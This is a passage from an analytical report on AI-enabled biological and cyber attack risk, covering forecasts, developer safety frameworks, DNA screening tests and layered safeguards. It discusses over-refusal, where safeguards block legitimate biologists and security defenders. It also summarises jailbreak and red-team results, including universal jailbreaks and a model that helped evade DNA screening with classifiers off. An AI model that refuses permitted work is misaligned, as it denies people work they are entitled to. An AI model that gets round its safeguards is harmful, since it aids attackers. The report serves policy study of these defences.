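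Governments are also still behind most of the most serious attempted attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed about 75 per cent of them were linked to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. This may be partly because criminals find other targets more profitable, but it also suggests that AI has so far spread theft and extortion more than the ability to damage a country.

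Anthropic similarly says that AI has cut the cost of an attack while leaving the potential payoff largely unchanged. If 10,000 new attackers each did $10 million of damage a year, the total would be $100 billion, or about 0.1 per cent of world GDP. That would be a serious crime wave, but civilisation could survive it. Frequent small attacks also give defenders practice and show them which precautions work. Ten thousand people able to start a pandemic would be far more dangerous.

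The record of cyber attacks refutes only the crude version of the argument, that any dangerous tool leads to disaster once it is common. It supports premises 1 and 2 but neither supports nor undermines premise 3, which concerns capabilities whose maximum damage is much higher.

The most harm these attacks can do may increase as societies connect more physical systems to the internet, because each one gives an intruder more to damage. Attackers who broke into an energy company claimed that they could control the chargers in customers' homes. Hackers could also steal access to unreleased AI models, which could be more dangerous than stealing data. One of the criminals in Anthropic's report attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased version of Claude, but every attempt failed.

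## What forecasters and experts expect

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tries to apply one risk model to both cyber and biological attacks. The model multiplies the number of attempts by their chance of success and by the harm each success does. Data on all three exist for cyber attacks, where investigators can count, for example, the companies that a hacker broke into with AI's help. There are almost no such data for biological attacks, because as far as anyone knows nobody has yet used AI to start an epidemic. A modeller therefore has to ask experts, and has no record of past attacks to check their answers against.

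Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 2 per cent for the chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* used this figure but warned that it was probably unreliable, partly because the survey was informal and did not adjust for who chose to answer. Most of the more careful work since comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects estimates from specialists and from superforecasters, the generalists with good track records whose figures Clancy used.

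### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast is an estimate of the chance of A if B happens. People who disagree about whether B will happen can use it to compare their views on what would follow. The overall forecast is the average of the conditional forecasts, each weighted by the chance of its condition.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2050 at 1 per cent if AI progress is slow and 5 per cent if it is rapid. If rapid progress had a one-in-four chance and slow progress were the only alternative, the overall risk would be (0.25 × 5%) + (0.75 × 1%) = 2 per cent. The experts' overall estimate, reported in the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*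 (2026), was also 2 per cent.

Factors other than faster AI progress may explain part of the difference between 1 and 5 per cent. A world with rapid progress might also have more intense rivalry between governments, for instance, which could be dangerous in itself.

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in 2025, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median answers were:

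| Assumption | Risk in the year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

These figures are rough. The median forecast was higher for an AI model that does well on a test than for one that enables half of all non-experts to make influenza, although the second should be more worrying. The safeguards are also demanding. Developers would have to keep the weights of frontier models private and stop users from tricking the models into giving unsafe answers, and major economies would have to make DNA suppliers check their customers and orders. The 0.4 per cent forecast therefore assumes conditions quite unlike the present ones, since open-weight models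 have recently trailed the best closed ones by only a few months.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. Working with SecureBio, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the forecast for 2028 should then have risen to about 1.5 per cent. But when the institute asked 77 forecasters a very similar question some months later, their median was still 0.3 per cent. Perhaps many of them hadn't heard about the test, or perhaps the earlier experts, who thought the result was years away, had pictured a much more capable AI than the one that achieved it. The panels may have differed in other ways too, but the comparison is a reason to doubt that conditional forecasts reliably predict what people will believe once the condition is met.

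### Predicting the laboratory trial

The 77 forecasters also predicted the result of Active Site's laboratory trial, in which novices with AI did no better overall than novices with only the internet. They were 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give these median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks:

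| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists knew the most about laboratory work but did worst, mainly because they overestimated novices in general. Going by the medians, they expected AI to multiply the success rate by only about 1.3, whereas the superforecasters expected it to double. The virologists were therefore arguably closer to the truth about the effect of AI itself. The groups were small, and chance could explain the differences between them.

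Forecasters expected AI to take years longer than it did to match experts on the written virology test, but they then greatly overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory trial. No simple correction, such as assuming that forecasters always underestimate AI, would have fixed both errors.

Before they knew the trial's result, the forecasters' median estimate of the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage was 0.3 per cent. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. Three months later, after seeing the result and one another's forecasts, 65 of them answered again, and the median fell to 0.2 per cent. By Parry and colleagues' count, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 made no change and nine raised theirs, although they write that most forecasters revised down slightly. Among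 the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent.

The range of answers also narrowed a lot. Parry and colleagues take this as evidence that information builds consensus. Learning may explain some of the narrowing, but people who see that their answer is far from everyone else's often move towards the middle whether or not they have learned anything about epidemics.

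### From laboratory skill to epidemics

The institute also asked forecasters how much gains in novices' laboratory skill would raise the risk of an outbreak. If a repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, a fivefold uplift, their median estimate of the yearly risk would roughly double, from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. If half of the AI group succeeded, the estimate would be 1.3 per cent.

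In the threshold formula, five times as many capable actors means five times the risk, provided the newcomers are as willing and as likely to succeed as the existing ones. The forecasters' smaller increase makes sense if much of the risk does not come from novices. Their definition of a human-caused outbreak included laboratory accidents, and states and trained scientists could also cause one. Suppose that 0.2 points of the 0.3 per cent come from such sources and stay fixed, while the other 0.1 rises in proportion to novices' success. A fivefold uplift would then give 0.7 per cent, exactly the forecast, and a tenfold uplift would give 1.2 per cent, close to the forecast of 1.3. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but their answers are consistent with novices accounting for about a third of today's risk, and for most of the risk if AI made them much more skilled.

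*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, considers only lone attackers and estimates a steeper rise. It assumes that AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. One would expect a steeper rise from a model that leaves out accidents and governments. But this model also relies partly on expert opinion, so it is not an independent check.

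Linking the forecasts to the access threshold requires an assumption about how often a large epidemic would grow into civilisational devastation. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is about 12,000 times smaller than Bostrom's bar for such devastation. If one in 30 epidemics of that size went on to reach the bar, a 0.3 per cent yearly risk of an outbreak would mean a one-in-10,000 yearly risk of devastation, the tolerated level used earlier as an example. The one-in-30 figure is only illustrative, and specialists and superforecasters have disagreed sharply about similar questions.

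### Where specialists and superforecasters part

The largest attempt to settle such disagreements was the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, argued in teams and revised their estimates. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert saw a 20 per cent chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of human extinction, compared with 9 and 1 per cent for the median superforecaster. Discussion and cash prizes for accuracy were meant to bring the two groups' estimates together, but the estimates did not converge, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

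On engineered pathogens, Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports these medians:

| By 2100, an engineered pathogen | Superforecasters | Biological risk specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Kills more than 1% of people within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| Kills at least 10% of people within five years | 0.8% | 3% |
| Causes human extinction | 0.01% | 1% |

The specialists' median forecast was less than four times the superforecasters' for a catastrophe, but a hundred times theirs for extinction. These medians imply that the specialists thought about one in three catastrophes would end in extinction, and the superforecasters about one in 80. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about whether anybody would survive the worst pandemics. This disagreement matters a great deal to someone who values the distant future, as Clancy's results showed, but much less for an access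 threshold based on Bostrom's bar of 15 per cent.

The specialists' figures come from just fourteen people in the survey before the tournament and seven in the one after it. Some had been recruited because they already studied existential risk. The organisers also kept extinction and the larger catastrophes out of the team discussions because they feared participants would come up with dangerous ideas. The persistent gap on those two questions is therefore weak evidence that argument can't close it.

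Some answers are also hard to reconcile. The specialists' median forecast was that no biological weapon would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, but they saw a 3 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Both could be true if the danger comes late in the century or from accidents. Williams suggests that the specialists may have been thinking of other routes, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen itself, or may not have connected their overall estimates to the ways a disaster could happen.

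The teams also disagreed about the historical rate. It was zero for most questions if they counted only confirmed biological attacks that killed enough people to qualify, and higher if they included attempts or suspected attacks. Many forecasters doubted that anyone would choose a weapon that is so hard to aim, an argument sceptics also draw from Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda.

### Surveys from 2026

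Later surveys have included more people but asked less specific questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. On average, the experts gave a 21 per cent chance that the use of AI for weapons or cyber attacks would cause catastrophic harm by 2030. Their average estimate fell to 12 per cent if practical, cost-effective precautions were taken.

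The Delphi figure looks far more alarming than the institute's yearly risk of 0.3 per cent, which adds up to about 1.5 per cent over five years, but the Delphi figure covers every kind of weapon as well as cyber attacks. It also counts a financial loss of more than $100 billion, about ten times the cost of NotPetya, as a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already costs the world about $500 billion a year, so an expert who added up many small losses could think AI would easily cause that much damage, while one who imagined a single event might not.

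The Delphi figure is also a mean, which a few very high answers can pull up, whereas the institute reports medians. The two can differ widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a survey of 1,321 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 per cent and whose mean estimate was 16.2 per cent.

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners for *AI and the Future of National Security*. Most had worked for the US government. Only 25 chose to answer the section on chemical and biological weapons, presumably because the subject interested them. Of these, 13 (52 per cent) thought AI favoured attackers and three (12 per cent) thought it favoured defenders. Seventy per cent said that AI already meaningfully increased the risk of biological weapons or would within three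 years. In written answers, they agreed that the main danger was wider access for less skilled people and states, but disagreed about how much AI's ability to design pathogens matters, since an attacker must still grow, store and spread them.

The institute's 2026 panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 70 per cent. Forecasters most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyber attacks, and less often from people deliberately using AI as a weapon, so these high figures only weakly support the worry about widespread access.

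These surveys are not fully independent of one another. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute worked on the analysis of the tournament's biological questions, the study of the laboratory trial and the national security survey. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led the national security survey, also co-wrote the Delphi study, and many of its authors served on its panel. Such overlap is normal in a small field, but it means that the same people and arguments can shape several results that appear separate.

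In September 2026 the institute launched a dashboard of catastrophe forecasts made by AI models. The models agree with one another much more than people do. The middle 90 per cent of their estimates of existential risk from AI ran from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent, compared with 0 to 70 per cent for the researchers. Since the models learned from much of the same text, their agreement may be no more informative than a single model's estimate. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), human experts' estimates became more uncertain as the AI abilities they had to imagine went further beyond anything yet seen. The AI models' estimates showed no such pattern, which suggests that the estimates did not account for a good reason for doubt.

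### Checking the forecasters

Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved quickly, and nobody knows whether their skill carries over to rare disasters decades away. Experts have a mixed record even on a disaster already under way. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public how bad the COVID-19 pandemic would be by the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). The experts were more accurate than the public but still substantially underestimated how bad it would be.

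Like the historical record, a decade without an engineered epidemic would barely show whose estimate of the risk is right. The chance of such a decade is 97 per cent if the true risk is 0.3 per cent a year, and 86 per cent if the risk is five times higher.

The wording of a question can also determine whether a forecast counts as correct. The institute's 2026 panel gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released both models.

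Some shorter-term forecasts will be easier to check. The trial forecasters predicted that 7 per cent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. The 2026 panel expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. If these forecasts prove accurate, that would be a reason to trust the forecasters more about laboratory skill and ordinary crime. It would be a much weaker reason to trust their forecasts of an engineered epidemic, because those include a guess at how many people would start a pandemic if they could.

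## Limits on access and how they performed when tested

The experts who expected safeguards to remove most of the epidemic risk that AI might add assumed that the safeguards would work, but some existing safeguards have stopped almost nothing when researchers tested them.

### The limits AI companies set for themselves

The three leading American AI developers each publish a framework that lists dangerous capabilities and says what the company will do when a model reaches them. The current versions are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers the models of Google DeepMind. Their biological and cyber levels are:

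| Level | Whose abilities it concerns | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical and biological weapons | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and using it catastrophically | Filters on the model, vetting of exempt users, rewards for finding flaws, security against theft |
| Anthropic: new chemical and biological weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | The model can replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists | Similar protections for more kinds of use, and advice to governments on early detection |
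| OpenAI: High, biology and chemistry | Novices with basic relevant training | Meaningful help towards a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Safeguards before release, tighter security |
| OpenAI: Critical, biology and chemistry | Experts, or the model alone | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can make a threat without human help | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
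| OpenAI: High, cyber | Attackers in general | The model removes obstacles to attacking on a larger scale | Safeguards before release and before wide internal use |
| OpenAI: Critical, cyber | The model, with little or no human help | It can exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or run new kinds of attack when given only a goal | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
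| Google: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Actors with low to medium resources | Extra expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI | A written safety case and internal review before release, tighter security |
| Google: cyber | Attackers in general | Enough help with major attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | The same |

The companies act before they have proof that a model has reached a given capability level. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stronger protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop weapons. Two months later, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat the new product as High capability in biology.

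Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's framework, had its first real test in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, and reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks. It released Astra two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning, with the protections described in its *Safety overview* (2026). By November, OpenAI had released two more models with the same cyber rating, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

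Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, although the company's best-known decision to withhold a model, Claude Mythos Preview, was about cyber attacks. The company restricts hacking through its usage rules and separate safeguards, which it has since extended to cover new ways of breaking widely used encryption (Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*).

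Competition has also weakened what the companies promise. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. The version adopted in February 2026 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations alone. It reasons that if careful companies stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI's policy allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change, and it must remain more protective than the rival. In these clauses, the companies themselves state premise 4, that market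 pressure works against restraint.

### What the frameworks leave out

Each of these frameworks is mainly used to assess how much risk one company's model adds. None measures how many people in the world are capable of catastrophic harm, which is what the access threshold concerns. If 24 releases by different companies each increased the number of capable actors by 10 per cent, no single release would look alarming, but together they would increase the number about tenfold.

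OpenAI and Google partly avoid this problem by using a fixed baseline. A model that helps novices far more than the tools of 2021 did will reach OpenAI's High level in biology even if rivals already offer the same help. But both companies also look at rival models when they decide whether their safeguards are good enough. Google reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few protections, its own release probably adds little risk. That reasoning is correct for any one release, but it means the industry as a whole could pass the access threshold while every company followed its own rules.

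For each danger, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) estimates the risk that the company's own systems add, and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. In February, Anthropic judged the overall risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new ones to be low but very uncertain. The industry-wide estimate assumes that every developer is as careful as Anthropic, but the number of capable actors depends more on the least careful supplier.

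The frameworks do set a strict limit on acceptable harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Bostrom's threshold for civilisational devastation is more than 100,000 times as many deaths, so a company that prevented every disaster that met OpenAI's definition would prevent the larger ones too.

### Screening DNA orders

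Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence will usually need to buy DNA. Many suppliers use software that compares each order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Staff review the matches and may ask the customer for identification or a reason for the order.

In 2024, a team led by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt reported that it had tested this system with the FBI's approval. The team tried to buy pieces of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped the order. Screening failed this test badly, but the result doesn't show that the virus is easy to make, because the pieces could not infect anyone as they arrived and turning them into a live virus would have taken a lot of skill.

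Better checks at each company would not be enough unless the companies also shared what they found. If a buyer sent a dangerous order to 38 suppliers and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of catching it, there would still be a 98 per cent chance that at least one missed it. To protect the whole market and not only itself, a supplier has to report a suspicious order to the police or to its competitors, not just quietly cancel it.

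A study led by Microsoft tested the software on its own. Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), writing in *Science*, used AI to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins, mostly toxins, and ran the sequences through four screening tools. One tool flagged only 23 per cent of them. The researchers told the software makers privately and helped them to write a fix before publishing. After the fix:

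- the tools flagged 72 per cent of all the variants on average
- they flagged 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work

The 97 per cent figure is more useful, because a variant that doesn't work isn't dangerous. But the researchers used a computer to predict which variants would work and never made them, so the share of working toxins that would still get through is uncertain. Most of these proteins also matter less to the access threshold than the 1918 virus does, because a toxin doesn't spread from person to person.

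The Microsoft team tested what good software can recognise, while Esvelt's team tested what suppliers do with orders. A tool that recognises 97 per cent of dangerous sequences won't help if a supplier doesn't run it, or runs it and ships the order anyway.

The law mostly leaves suppliers of synthetic DNA to decide whether to screen orders. In the United States, a 2024 framework required researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, but it did not bind private buyers. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. That July, the government promised stronger screening in its AI Action Plan, but the bills that would make screening compulsory for every supplier are still pending. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which the European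 Parliament and the member states must still approve. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024.

### Safeguards on hosted models

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can train the model to refuse dangerous requests. It can also add classifiers, which are smaller programs that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous material. Afterwards, it can review conversations and ban people who misuse the model. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give answers that its developer has tried to prevent.

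In January 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that they had tried 10,000 computer-written jailbreaks on one of the company's models. Other results come from OpenAI and from SecureBio (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*.

| Test | Weaker protection | Stronger protection |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons questions, January 2025 | 14% blocked without classifiers | 95.6% blocked with them |
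| OpenAI, hacking requests, September 2026 | 59% refused by the previous model | 91.5% refused by Astra |
| SecureBio, requests for help in evading DNA screening, autumn 2026 | Few refused by an early version with classifiers off | All refused with full safeguards |

These percentages describe sets of test questions, so they don't show what share of real attackers would fail. An attacker can try again, and if each request had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, as in OpenAI's test, eight attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses a request once will often refuse similar ones. Repeated attempts also give OpenAI more chances to notice the attacker. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users the company considers higher risk.

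A person making a weapon would need good answers to many questions over several months, so testers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack its classifiers and set eight questions of increasing difficulty. Of 339 participants, four got past all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Although only about 1 per cent of participants succeeded, anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can share it with people who could never have found it themselves.

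Safeguards have become harder to beat. The expert time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Seven hours will discourage a casual user, but not someone prepared to spend a year in a laboratory. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by December 2025.

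Anthropic has since automated part of the search for weaknesses. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal of matching or exceeding the hundreds of outside testers who earn rewards for finding flaws in its chemical and biological classifiers. It compared its automated system with the reward programmes it had run from April to September 2026, and declared the goal complete in October. Automation should help the company find flaws sooner, but the comparison doesn't show how many are left.

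SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra illustrates why companies use more than one layer of safeguards. OpenAI gave SecureBio early access to the model on 26 October 2026. With the classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused to help with evading DNA screening, although earlier models had refused. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request. The version with full safeguards had refused throughout, so an ordinary customer would not have noticed that one layer had stopped working.

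Most safeguards cover only the most dangerous material. About nine in ten volunteers in the biology trial by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty getting useful dual-use information from models with their normal safeguards. That isn't necessarily a failure, because most such information also has ordinary uses, but a model that scores well at refusing the most dangerous questions can still give a lot of help with the rest.

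#### Refusing the wrong people

Safeguards also stop legitimate work. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary conversations, but wrongful refusals don't fall evenly across users. If 2 per cent of conversations were about biology and all the extra refusals fell on them, biologists would have 19 per cent of their conversations refused. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that a later version refused only 0.05 per cent of traffic, which would be 2.5 per cent of biologists' conversations on the same assumptions.

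The people most likely to lose access are those whose work most resembles an attack, such as virologists, vaccine developers and people who look for security flaws to fix. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and even long tasks unrelated to hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) pointed out that agencies and businesses would lose some help while AI-assisted attacks were increasing.

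Better training can reduce this conflict. OpenAI reports that Astra handles unsafe requests better than its predecessor and also refuses fewer harmless ones. But some requests, such as the bird flu questions that Anthropic saw, can't be judged by their wording, so the company has to know who is asking.

### Managed access and Claude Mythos Preview

Under managed access, a supplier gives a tool only to identified users for stated purposes, and monitors their use. Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known example in AI.

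Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and said it would not sell it to the general public. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million of free use. The partners were to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had an equally good model.

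How much time this bought depends on what counts as an equally good model:

- **About two weeks, for a rival's hosted model.** OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale in late April, and it did about as well as Mythos Preview on AISI's cyber tests. It came with safeguards that were meant to stop customers from using those abilities to attack.
- **Four months, by Amodei's count.** This is how long he says Anthropic held Mythos back.
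- **About five months, for an open-weight model.** Zhipu's latest model had apparently caught up at building exploits by September.

The open-weight figure matters most for widespread access, but five months helps only if defenders can act in that time. When Anthropic announced the model, it said that more than 99 per cent of the flaws found were still unfixed. Finding flaws had become much faster than fixing them, and most of the organisations slowest to install updates were not among the partners.

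There is little evidence on how well managed access kept the wrong people out. No attempt to distil the Mythos models has been detected, which is mildly encouraging. But within weeks of the announcement, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised people had been using Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said it was investigating. Nobody has published figures on what share of unsuitable applicants such a programme turns away, or how much misuse its monitoring catches.

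If each of the fifty organisations gave the model to 100 employees, 5,000 people would have it. That is far fewer than would have it after a public release, and employers know at least something about who these people are. But someone with authorised access can still be the attacker, as in the FBI's account of the 2001 anthrax letters.

OpenAI has tried to restrict access to particular abilities instead of withholding a whole model. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with ordinary paying customers to follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders later. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) also lists trust-based access among the safeguards for a model for life scientists. Ordinary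 customers lose much less this way than if the company withheld the model completely, but the company has to rely on its safeguards to stop everyone else from using the restricted abilities.

Managed access also gives a private company the power to decide who counts as a defender. Anthropic's first partners were mostly large and American. A small hospital or a foreign software team may need the same help but have no way to show that it deserves it. This is a stronger reason for fair and open admission rules, perhaps applied by an outside body, than for giving everyone the ability, because the hospital would then face better-equipped attackers too.

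### Safeguards that have to survive release

Hosted safeguards and managed access depend on the developer keeping control of the model, which it gives up when it publishes the weights. A developer that wants to publish a model safely therefore has to make sure the model lacks the dangerous ability before releasing it.

One approach is to remove dangerous material from a model's training text. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several fairly small models from scratch after filtering out documents on dangerous biology. The filtered models did little better than guessing on a test of such knowledge, but did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by training them further on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after a model has learned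 it, had failed after far less of this training.

Anthropic got a more modest result in a similar experiment that year. On questions about weapons, filtering reduced a model's advantage over random guessing by about a third, with no clear loss on harmless tasks. The two results aren't directly comparable because the models, filters and tests were different.

Filtering has two serious limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it, so filtering protects best against people who don't already have the right documents. A model that reasons well may also work out some of what its developer removed. Anthropic's experiments on copying support this concern, since models gained dangerous abilities from exchanges that contained little about weapons. Filtering may therefore protect less as models improve. The most important test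 would be on larger models, but these are the most expensive to train both with and without filtering.

Specialised biological models raise the same problem. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA sequences, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. Other researchers later restored some of the model's missing ability. The exclusion is still a barrier, but a weak one for a model that can't be recalled once released, because people with the right skills can partly undo it.

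Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The resulting model was still less capable than OpenAI's hosted model o3, and it was below the High level in both subjects. This is a better test than checking whether the published model refuses harmful requests, because it allows for attackers removing the refusals. But it covers only the techniques the researchers had in 2025, and anyone who kept a copy of the model could apply better ones later.

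Mistakes with open models are much more serious. After SecureBio reported a fault in GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI supplied a corrected version within a week. If OpenAI had already published the weights, it could still have released a better version, but every copy of the faulty one would have kept working.

A developer can still reduce the risk by delaying open release. Open models trail the best closed ones by months, and a developer could lengthen that gap for the most dangerous abilities while defenders prepare. Google allows the open release of a model that has reached one of its critical levels if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. That judgement has to hold for as long as copies of the model exist.

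### How much protection several barriers give

Since none of these barriers is perfect, most safety plans combine them. Suppose an attacker has to get past three barriers, such as a model's safeguards, a check on who the user is and DNA screening, and each stops 90 per cent of attempts. If they fail independently, the share of attempts that gets through all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in 1,000

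Now suppose the three barriers share a weakness, so that any attempt that gets past one also gets past the others. Each barrier still stops 90 per cent of attempts when tested by itself, but one attempt in ten gets through all three, so the combination is no better than a single barrier.

Even a rare weakness shared by all the barriers can let many more attempts through. Suppose that each of three barriers stops 90 per cent of all attempts, but that one attempt in 100 can pass all three. If the barriers fail independently for the other 99, about 1.1 per cent of attempts get through, roughly 11 times as many as if the barriers were fully independent.

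The earlier threshold formula shows what this means for access. It assumed a tolerated risk of one in 10,000 a year and a one-in-a-million yearly chance that a capable actor attacks. If nothing except these barriers stopped an attack, the limits would be:

| How the barriers fail | Attempts that get through | Capable actors society could tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| No barriers | All | 100 |
| All three share one weakness | One in 10 | 1,000 |
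| One attempt in 100 can pass everything | About one in 93 | About 9,300 |
| Independently | One in 1,000 | 100,000 |

Real barriers probably share weaknesses. A patient and skilled attacker is more likely than average to get past each one. An insider may have both authorised access to an AI model and a laboratory account that DNA suppliers trust. The failure of one barrier could also weaken another. SecureBio tests whether models will help people evade DNA screening, and if a model did, a failure of its safeguards would weaken the screening too.

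An attacker may also be able to avoid some barriers by using an open-weight model. If the model is good enough, the attacker doesn't face the safeguards on hosted models or the checks on their users, which leaves only DNA screening. If screening stopped 90 per cent of attempts, it would let through 10 in 100. If it performed as it did in Esvelt's test, it would let through about 95 in 100.

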